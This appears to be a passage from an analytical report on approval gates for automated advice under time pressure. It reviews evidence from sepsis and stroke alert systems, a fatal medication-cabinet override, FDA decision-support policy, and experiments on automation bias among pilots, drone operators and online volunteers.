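Few published figures come this close to measuring the delay an approval gate would cause. Clinicians who suspected sepsis could start treatment without answering the TREWS alert, so it was not a consent gate. If treatment had depended on the answer, 47% of alerts would have delayed it by more than an hour and 27% by more than three. The real delays may have been shorter, since a busy doctor could treat the patient first and fill in the page later.

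Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so they were not accepting every alert. The figures don't show how many of the other 62% they wrongly dismissed. The system also missed 18% of sepsis cases, so clinicians had no alert to evaluate for those patients.

The best-known TREWS result comes from 6,877 patients with sepsis. Those whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.1 points. If prompt confirmation caused the difference, it would save about one life for every 30 patients confirmed within three hours.

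The comparison can't show that prompt confirmation saved anyone, because nobody randomised how fast clinicians responded. Doctors will probably confirm sepsis sooner in a patient with a high fever and a clear source of infection than in one who is confused and has several illnesses. The patients with obvious sepsis might be more likely to survive anyway.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of patients with obvious sepsis and 20% of those with unclear symptoms die, and that how quickly a clinician confirms the alert has no effect on survival.

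| Group of 100 patients | Obvious cases | Unclear cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 80 | 20 | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Confirmed later or never | 40 | 60 | 4 + 12 = 16 |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut the death rate by four percentage points even though it has no effect. Statistical adjustment can correct this only if the records include how clear each case was. Staffing could create the same false impression, because an overstretched ward will answer alerts late and may also give worse care. Conversely, the comparison would understate the benefit of prompt confirmation if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

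*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) calls this work a "trial" that showed reduced mortality, which makes it sound stronger than it is. A stronger study would hide a random half of the alerts, as the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial did. To test the confirmation step itself, a hospital would have to show every alert but require a response to only half.

Other sepsis software has performed much worse. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that when outside researchers tested a widely used commercial model on 38,455 hospital stays, it detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. At that rate, a clinician has to check about eight alerts to find one real case. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023.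 If that advice had required a clinician's consent, most of it would never have reached a patient, whether it was right or wrong.

The Epic model also relied largely on signs that doctors were already suspicious. Its reported success at identifying high-risk patients was 87% overall, but fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who agrees with the model's alert is therefore partly confirming her own earlier suspicion, and it would be easy to miss in an approval log that her agreement is not an independent check.

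There is less randomised evidence on sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, only three of which measured real-world results. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, which randomised groups instead of individual patients. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. The trial is better evidence than the TREWS comparison that an alert changes what staff do, but faster antibiotics do not by themselves show that fewer patients died.

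*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies that measured deaths. Patients in departments with alerts had a 19% lower risk of dying (confidence interval 9% to 29%) but about the same risk of needing intensive care. The alerts probably help somewhat, but hospitals that install them often also retrain staff and change their procedures, and simple before-and-after studies can't separate these effects.

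### Stroke alerts that don't wait for the usual reading

In some strokes, a clot blocks one of the large arteries supplying the brain. Specialists can often remove the clot by threading a device through a blood vessel. Patients do better the sooner this procedure, called thrombectomy, starts. Usually, someone must recognise the blockage on a scan before the hospital assembles the thrombectomy team.

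In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested a faster sequence at four Houston-area stroke centres. Software from Viz.ai analysed each scan and sent an alert to the care team's phones if it detected a blockage. Transmission and analysis took less than five minutes on average. The alert arrived well before a person read the scan, and often before the scan was available on the hospital's viewing system. Team members could check the images on their phones and message each other in the same app.

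The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all four hospitals started without the alerts and switched them on one at a time. The order was random, except that the main academic hospital went last. Staggering the dates makes it easier to separate the software's effect from a general improvement over time. The researchers compared 140 patients treated before the switch with 103 treated after it.

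| Measure | Before alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to start of thrombectomy | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Median time from first scan to start of thrombectomy | 85 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Functionally independent after 90 days | 32% | 42% |
| Died | 31% | 13% |

After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the alerts shortened the time from arrival to treatment by 11.2 minutes (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The difference in independence was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to settle whether saving 11 minutes improves recovery. The fall in deaths was statistically significant, but it is hard to believe that treating patients 11 minutes sooner caused it. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues call the explanation unclear and suggest that the groups may have differed in where the clots were and how often patients bled.

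Skipping a wait explains only part of the 11 minutes saved. The hospitals introduced the alert, the phone images and the group messaging together, and staff may have hurried because colleagues could see how long they were taking. Still, nearly ten of those minutes were saved between the scan and the procedure, which is where an early alert and better coordination would help.

This is parallel review, and its division of labour seems right for emergencies. The software's advice was enough for the team to start preparing, but not for them to put a device into a patient's artery. Doctors could check the images while the team got ready and cancel the procedure if the software was wrong.

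The price is unnecessary preparation. In the notation of the gate formula, let F be the harm done by one false mobilisation. Starting work before the check, instead of after it, is worthwhile if:

(1 − q)·h·d > q·F

If half the alerts are false and the check takes 11 minutes, skipping the check is better only if a false mobilisation does less harm than an 11-minute delay does to one stroke patient. If nine in ten are false, it must do less harm than a delay of about 73 seconds. The trial can't show whether Houston met this condition, because it included only patients who had a thrombectomy and so left out any harm from false alarms, such as a surgeon being called away from another patient.

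Other studies have found similar reductions in delay, but with weaker methods. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Field and colleagues of 262 patients, in which thrombectomy began 15 minutes sooner and transfers from outlying hospitals were 37 minutes faster after a hospital network adopted the software. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) also reported faster treatment in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, which compared 84 patients treated before the software was introduced with 138 treated afterward. One of the authors works for Viz.ai.

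Both were before-and-after comparisons, and stroke centres are always trying to treat patients faster because their certification depends partly on treatment times. In Houston, times did not improve noticeably within either period, and adjusting for a trend left the estimated saving almost unchanged. But the adjusted confidence interval ran from about half a minute to 22 minutes, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain even in the best trial.

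### Taking a drug before the pharmacist's review

Many hospital wards keep drugs in locked, computer-controlled cabinets. Normally a doctor orders a drug, a pharmacist reviews the order, and the cabinet then releases the drug to the nurse. The pharmacist's review is an approval gate on a human decision, with no AI involved. Most cabinets also have an authorised "override" that lets a nurse take certain drugs before the review.

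The bypass exists because some patients can't wait for a pharmacist's review. A patient having a prolonged seizure needs medicine within minutes, and the pharmacist may have a long queue or be working in another building. Under American accreditation standards, a pharmacist should generally review orders first, except when the delay could harm the patient.

In December 2017, a nurse's override of a medication cabinet at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville contributed to the death of Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient. Her doctor had ordered Versed, a sedative, to calm her during a scan. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into the cabinet but didn't find Versed, because it was listed under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, searched again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey died the next day.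 In 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The doctor's order was correct, so a pharmacist reviewing it would have had nothing to reject. The normal route would still have helped, because it limits a nurse to the drugs ordered for her patient, and vecuronium was not one of them. The override removed both the pharmacist's review and that limit. An approval step can protect people by narrowing the available choices, even when the reviewer never catches an error. A designer who adds a bypass should therefore check what else it disables.

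Overrides exist for emergencies, and Murphey's anxiety about a scan was not one. Vaught told the state nursing board that staff used overrides every day, partly to get around delays during a change of computer systems, and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. A hospital pharmacy official testified at the trial that the technical problems had ended weeks earlier. Vaught was defending herself, and her count covers only one patient. But if her figure is roughly right, overrides had become a routine way to get medicine on that unit, and using one would no longer have felt like a warning.

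After the death, medication-safety experts urged hospitals to require at least five letters in a cabinet search. Typing "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium. Removing all paralysing drugs from the override list would be riskier, because doctors sometimes need them urgently to insert a breathing tube. Hospitals could instead keep them in a sealed emergency kit, or require a second nurse to confirm the name on the vial. A hospital should also count its overrides by ward and check how many involved a real emergency. If most did not, the normal route is probably too slow, and punishing nurses won't make it faster.

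### FDA policy when there is no time to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a policy for software that advises clinicians under time pressure. The policy determines when having a human reviewer is enough to keep the software from being regulated as a medical device, but it doesn't require an approval gate.

Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as symptoms and guidelines, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let her review the basis of each recommendation so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software, a condition known as Criterion 4. In guidance reissued on 29 January, FDA (2026) takes the position that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" doesn't meet Criterion 4, because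 the clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the recommendation.

Software that fails the test can still be sold, but as a device under FDA oversight. The Houston stroke software, for instance, had FDA clearance before the trial. US policy thus puts more weight on checking the software beforehand when a reviewer has no time to check its advice. The EU's AI Act regulates the software too, and also requires people who can oversee and override it during use. The US reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a paramedic with fifteen seconds to review the advice can't make up for a badly tested model.

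The January 2026 revision changed little for urgent software. Under the 2022 guidance, FDA considered that time-critical software failed both Criterion 4 and Criterion 3, which concerns supporting a professional's judgment instead of directing it. FDA has now removed time pressure from Criterion 3 but kept it in Criterion 4, as its staff explained in a March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Failing any one of the four criteria is enough to make software a device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) likewise concludes that the approach to time-critical software "remains the same". One passage in the revision still treated urgent software as failing Criterion 3, which may be an oversight, according to National Law Review (2026).

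FDA loosened its policy mainly for software that gives a single recommendation. It had defended its stricter reading as recently as January 2025, when it rejected a petition against the 2022 guidance, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things New FDA Updates Flip Expectations for the Med Tech Industry* (2026). FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The change doesn't cover urgent uses, so a tool that recommends a treatment route for chronic back pain can qualify, but one for acute back pain after an injury can't. FDA's briefing slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), also list stroke and sepsis alarms as devices.

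FDA justifies this line by arguing that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Another law firm, Cooley, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the agency's concern rests on a single source from 2004. That is thin support for a rule with such large commercial consequences, though later laboratory studies have also examined the problem. Even without automation bias, a clinician can't review the reasons for a recommendation if she has no time to read them.

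A more practical weakness is that FDA still doesn't define "time-critical", as Covington points out. The agency's examples include software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. A doctor may have plenty of time to review a prediction made a day ahead, but has almost none during a cardiac arrest. FDA could borrow the nuclear industry's idea of a time margin and treat software as time-critical if, in realistic tests, clinicians need longer to check its advice than the patient can safely wait.

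## Experiments on approving automated advice under time pressure

Experimenters can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors, setting a time limit and counting how many errors each reviewer stops. In most of the experiments below, reviewers with less time stopped fewer errors. But the most detailed figures come from online volunteers solving puzzles, and the participants most like emergency staff are airline pilots and military officers. Making reviewers decide before they see the advice is the remedy with the best evidence. It raised the catch rate but took about 17 seconds longer per case.

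### Pilots who approved more than they knew

Air traffic controllers send pilots instructions called clearances, for example to descend to a certain altitude. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) studied pilots whose aircraft proposed how to carry out a clearance and needed the pilot's consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents. Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot should have caught, giving 240 chances to refuse or intervene.

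An earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), distinguished goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is faulty. It might break another rule of the flight or tell the pilot to descend to an altitude above her current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out badly, doing less or more than the pilot expects, or something she doesn't want.

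The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives the example of a pilot who selects a different landing runway. Some flight computers then also delete the altitude limits stored for the descent, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect those limits. The pilot has approved the runway change without knowing that she was also approving the deletion.

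Olson explains that pilots in automated cockpits mostly check whether the things they expect have happened, so they are unlikely to look for anything else the automation has done. Dispatchers could likewise miss a second effect of an approval. For example, the click that accepts "transfer to the nurse line" might also release the ambulance nearest to the caller for other work. The approval screen should therefore list everything the click will change.

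Time pressure makes this kind of checking worse. According to research that Olson summarises, people in a hurry use less information, give more weight to the sources they consider most important, and stick to one strategy. A hurried reviewer is therefore likely to read the main recommendation and skip its side effects. Reviewers can also miss an error when they look in the right place. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

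In her doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that trust affected how well pilots detected conflicts when they had to judge both an air traffic controller's instruction and the computer's way of carrying it out. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, but so did pilots with low trust in the automation. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well and couldn't predict what it would do. Given this result, telling reviewers to be suspicious of software may not make them better at finding its mistakes.

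Olson also describes a system that loaded clearances directly into the flight computer, so pilots didn't have to type them. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to fix the autopilot, even though it was working correctly. Entering the altitude by hand had apparently made pilots think about it. A control room that replaces typing with an "accept" button saves time but could lose the unplanned check that typing provided.

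These cockpits date from the 1990s, and their automation followed fixed rules. Olson and Sarter blamed both poor feedback from the system and pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Displays have presumably improved since then, but modern AI is often harder to predict than a flight computer.

### Missile retargeting and a thirty-second veto

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that a controller could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend which missile to redirect. The 64 participants were engineering students who had about 90 minutes of training and passed a quiz. Each student chose a missile for a newly discovered target twice, once with recommendations and once without, using a printed chart. Other students timed them with stopwatches.

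For half of the students, the recommendation was wrong because it didn't account for intelligence that they had but the algorithm couldn't use. A human reviewer should be most useful in this situation. The students decided faster with a recommendation, but they were significantly less likely to choose correctly when it was wrong than when it was right. Wrong recommendations did not slow them down. Students who noticed the contradiction would probably have taken longer to decide, so many may not have noticed it.

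In a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, which Cummings and Guerlain summarise, pilots given accurate advice did better than those given none, and pilots given wrong advice did worse. The missile experiment didn't establish that wrong advice was worse than none. After it, the designers left recommendations out of their next prototype, which showed only which missiles could reach the target.

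Unlike the missile experiment, a later experiment with simulated drones included a veto window. In Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, 12 participants with drone, military or pilot experience each supervised four armed drones during two half-hour sessions. Three of them used a version that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within a window of up to 30 seconds. The other nine used one of three versions in which operators armed and fired the weapons themselves.

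Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and an operator who missed the message could destroy the wrong target, whichever version she was using. Operators made this mistake seven times in the busy sessions and once in the quieter ones. Each participant had up to three chances to make it in a busy session and two in a quiet one, so the error rates were at least 19% and 4%, respectively.

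Cummings and Mitchell saw signs of automation bias in the veto group and argued that veto windows may be unsuitable where a wrong action would do great harm, as with weapons. Their advice is sensible, but the experiment gives it little support. The number of wrong targets hit did not differ significantly between versions, and only three participants used each version. Operators who fired by hand with the most basic display also hit more wrong targets than the two groups with better displays. An operator who doesn't know about a cancellation can press the fire button as easily as she can let a countdown run out, so requiring her consent won't help unless the approval screen shows the cancellation.

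Ruff and colleagues compared consent and veto designs more directly, in two studies with up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report that the consent design performed best in one study and that the other found no difference. The pilots who preferred consent in the earlier survey may have been right, but these experiments don't settle which design catches more errors.

With a veto window, the reviewer has to decide when to step in. If she objects early, she may have little evidence that anything is wrong, but if she waits for more, the window may close. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a proposed air traffic system and examined this dilemma with them. A consent gate holds the action until the reviewer approves it, so she can wait for more evidence, but waiting may delay the patient's care.

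### What a timer does to the review of AI advice

The most useful figures on AI advice come from Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues' *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). They recruited paid participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and asked them to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for choosing a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason each time.

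In an experiment with 159 people, some saw the advice along with the puzzle. Others had to choose a medicine first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. A control group got no advice. Everyone worked in five-minute shifts, and every other shift had timers on the screen. One timer counted down the recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but the only thing that happened at zero was that the digits turned red.

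Each catch rate below is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants did not follow. The score counts an inferior medicine as half right.

| Arrangement | Catch rate, no timer | Catch rate, timer | Time per puzzle, no timer | Time per puzzle, timer | Score, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 63 seconds | 41 seconds | 0.59 |
| Advice first | 49% | 44% | 48 seconds | 39 seconds | 0.72 |
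| Decide first | 63% | 58% | 65 seconds | 56 seconds | 0.75 |

The timer lowered the catch rate by five percentage points in both groups that got advice. For people who saw the advice first, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison was also flawed, because people who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers. This time, among people who saw the advice first, those with timers followed significantly more bad advice than those without.

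If reviewers in a control room behave the same way, they could keep checking hastily for some time after a rush of calls ends.

The scores are less encouraging than the catch rates. People who saw the advice first and worked against the timer scored just 0.72, after 39 seconds of thought per puzzle, while always following the AI would have scored 0.70. They would have scored about 0.83 if they had accepted all the good advice and chosen the best medicine whenever they rejected bad advice. So they must have lost most of the possible gain by rejecting good advice or replacing bad advice with a poor choice of their own.

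An approval gate can avoid part of that loss. When a paramedic rejects advice to withhold an ambulance, the service sends one, so she doesn't have to find a better answer herself, as she would when choosing among five medicines. But wrongly rejecting good advice still sends an ambulance that isn't needed, and an experiment that reports only the catch rate would not show this.

People also differed in how readily they followed bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who followed more of it and those who followed less, and a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half. In an exploratory analysis, only the more sceptical group did better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone. Gaube and colleagues call this "synergy" and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight.

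A service might therefore want to test potential reviewers under pressure before giving them the job, because a calm training session may reveal little about who will check the advice carefully on a busy night. In the experiment with 159 people, behaviour in an opening shift predicted which group a person would be in later if the shift had a timer, but not if it didn't. These comparisons involved only 59 and 41 people, so the difference needs confirming.

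### Shorter limits and real officers

Many emergency decisions must be made in much less than a minute. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two experiments with limits under 30 seconds. Rieger and Manzey gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of luggage. Participants performed worse with the shorter limit, whether or not they had automated advice, and they agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Participants detected fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

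The second task is quite similar to an approval gate for dispatch. Its results suggest that reviewers are more likely to find errors in the advice under the longer time limit, even when the shorter one gives them enough time to read it.

Salatino and colleagues then tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The participants played drone operators who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. In some blocks, they got an AI recommendation after reading the scenario. If they didn't answer in time, the experiment moved on to the next scenario.

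Participants attacked in 95.8% of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 1.8% of cases where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of morally difficult cases, where an attack endangered civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger allied troops. The researchers report no significant effect of either the AI or the time limit on these choices. They suggest that time pressure may increase reliance on AI, but they didn't report how often the advice was wrong or how often participants followed wrong advice, so a catch rate can't be calculated.

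The study did find that officers felt less responsible when they had AI advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 75 without the advice and 69 with it. They also felt slightly less responsible with 4 seconds than with 15, at 71 compared with 73. Both differences are small, and feeling less responsible doesn't necessarily mean checking less carefully. But one reason for naming a reviewer is to make someone feel answerable for the decision, and AI advice may weaken that feeling a little even in trained officers.

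Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people who had longer to make their final decision were more likely to follow the AI, so more time doesn't always make people more sceptical. Participants gave an initial answer before the final one and generally stuck to it.

This result is compatible with the others if people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they start with, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer short of time would then accept advice she sees first, but keep her own answer if she formed it before seeing the advice, even if the AI is right. Swaroop and colleagues also expected time pressure to strengthen anchoring. If this explanation is correct, the order in which a control room shows information determines which mistakes its reviewers make when they are busy.

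Experiments need to measure how serious accepted errors are as well as how many there are, because time pressure may make them more serious without making them more common, as it seemed to in the pathology experiment described earlier. For an ambulance service, a few severe errors could be worse than many small ones.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are ways of making people think before they accept AI advice. People followed bad advice less often when they were asked to decide before seeing it. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others.

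Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment found the same benefit, but only under time pressure. With timers, people who decided before seeing the advice followed significantly less bad advice than people who saw the advice first. They were also slower, and their scores were not significantly better. Buçinca co-authored this study too, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

In the smaller experiment, deciding first took 17 seconds longer per puzzle, with or without a timer, and the catch rate was 14 percentage points higher. The formula for when a gate is worthwhile can be used to weigh the higher catch rate against the delay. Suppose again that one recommendation in twenty is wrong and that a wrong action does twice as much harm as a right one does good (q = 0.05, W = 20, G = 10). The 14 extra points then prevent 0.14 units of harm per recommendation. If a minute's delay loses 0.5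 units of benefit, the extra 17 seconds lose 0.13, so deciding first is only just worthwhile. If a minute loses 0.05 units, which is more realistic for advice to withhold an ambulance, the extra 17 seconds lose about 0.01, and deciding first is clearly worthwhile.

That calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that deciding first doesn't make people reject more good advice. Fogliato and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues discuss, suggest that experts may pay less attention to advice after putting effort into their own decision. Fogliato and colleagues also found no difference in the time people took, so the 17 seconds may be specific to puzzles that require a lot of reading.

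An experienced dispatcher may have an opinion after half a minute of a call. She could record it with one click, for example "ambulance" or "nurse line", before the software showed its advice, so the service would know what she would have done alone. If she and the software agreed, the call could go ahead at once, and a paramedic would review only the disagreements. That would save time, but it would let through any mistake that the dispatcher and the software both made.

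### Explanations, uncertainty and a second reviewer

There is little sign in these experiments that a short explanation is enough to stop people from following bad advice. Every recommendation in the alien puzzles came with a reason, and people who saw the advice first still followed about half of the bad recommendations, so a plausible one-line reason can't replace checking the rules. Since nobody got advice without a reason, the results don't show whether the reasons helped or how much time they took to read.

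A short reason might even mislead the dispatcher. If the screen shows "nurse line, because the caller reports dizziness after standing up", the dispatcher can confirm that the caller reported dizziness without asking whether his speech is slurred. Explanations on approval screens would be more useful if they included what is still unknown, such as "nobody has asked about speech or weakness in the arms". Dispatchers would need a few seconds to read this and perhaps have to ask the caller another question, and a service should test whether they catch more of the AI's mistakes as a result.

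Showing how uncertain the advice is might also help. In the drone experiment, one version of the display highlighted periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded. Its predictions for the next five minutes were very likely to be right, and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less reliable, but the display showed both in the same way. Under heavy workload, operators treated them as equally certain. They kept asking commanders to delay attacks, which added to their work, and they performed worst of the four groups. Cummings and Mitchell did not test a display that showed the difference, so there is a good argument for showing uncertainty, but the benefit has not been measured. Uncertainty shown as a number takes hardly any time to read, but a busy reviewer could ignore that too.

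Another option is to make reviewers take longer. In work by Rastogi and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues, people with more time per task relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's suggestion. This contrasts with Cao's finding, perhaps because the two studies gave the extra time at different points in the decision. A forced wait gives reviewers more time but can't make them use it. In Levy and colleagues' study of a clinical annotation task, people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong and were still less accurate on them.

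A service can also withhold advice that is likely to be worse than the reviewer's own judgment. Noti and Chen did this in a task about predicting reoffending, and people and AI together became more accurate. Withholding advice should save time, but people relied more on the advice when they saw it less often. Swaroop and colleagues found the same effect without time pressure. They found no significant effect under time pressure, possibly because people already relied heavily on the AI.

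A second reviewer should catch some of what the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer catches 44% of bad advice, as the hurried volunteers did, and either can reject it. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 69%, compared with 58% for one person deciding first. Reviewing at the same time would take only as long as the slower reviewer needs, while reviewing one after the other would add about 39 seconds.

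But their mistakes are probably related. Gaube and colleagues point out that error detection depends partly on how easy the errors are to spot. Suppose half the errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 80% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer catches 8%. Each reviewer still catches 44% overall, but the pair now catches only 56%, because both miss most of the subtle errors.

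Two reviewers also reject more good advice. If each wrongly rejects one good recommendation in fifty, together they could reject almost one in twenty-five. As with wildfire cameras, a second reviewer would probably help more with new evidence than with the same evidence, so that reviewer could be a nurse who can see the patient's medical history. These are calculations, not experimental results, but a dispatch centre could check them fairly easily by having pairs of staff review recordings of old calls.

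### Rare errors, real stakes and routine

Experimenters have to make the AI's errors common to get results in a reasonable time. In the alien puzzles, 40% of the recommendations were wrong or inferior, so someone working for 20 minutes at 39 seconds per puzzle saw about 12 bad ones. If the AI had been wrong 2% of the time, as in the best of the triage studies described earlier, most participants would have seen one or none. Experimenters need about 100 wrong recommendations to estimate, to within ten percentage points, how often people catch them. At a 2% error rate, that requires about 5,000 recommendations in total.

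Reviewers in real services may be less alert than the volunteers because they will see many correct recommendations in a row. Salatino and colleagues cite research linking more reliable automation to more overreliance. Upgrading the model could therefore reduce the value of the gate both by leaving fewer errors to catch and by making the reviewer worse at catching them.

The alien puzzles gave a one-line recommendation with a one-line reason. A current language model can write a specific, well-organised argument for the wrong decision, and a reviewer with 15 seconds might find that harder to reject.

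Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. The best performer in each group of puzzle-solvers won three dollars, and the best drone operator won fifty. Someone deciding about a real stroke patient has much more reason to be careful, but may also be frightened, tired or worried about running out of ambulances. They may also have to explain rejecting the advice to a manager, which participants in an experiment do not.

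The sessions were also short. The code reviewers described earlier became more lenient over many reviews, a change researchers can't observe in a session of 20 or 30 minutes. Even the drone operators, who trained for up to two hours, spent only an hour on the task itself.

A dispatch centre could test its own reviewers over a much longer period. It could start with recorded calls and planted errors during training shifts, similar to the simulator tests suggested for nuclear plants. However, staff would know they were being tested and would probably be more careful than usual.

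To test reviewers in conditions closer to routine work, the centre could occasionally show false "no ambulance" advice on live calls for which an ambulance had already left, without telling the reviewer about the ambulance. If the reviewer accepted the advice, the ambulance would still continue to the patient. The centre would need to tell staff about the tests in advance, reveal each one immediately afterwards, and suspend them on busy nights, because each test takes up some of a reviewer's attention. With ten reviewers on duty, one test per reviewer per shift would produce about 100 known errors in ten shifts. Repeating the exercise after six months would also show whether reviewers had stopped checking the advice.
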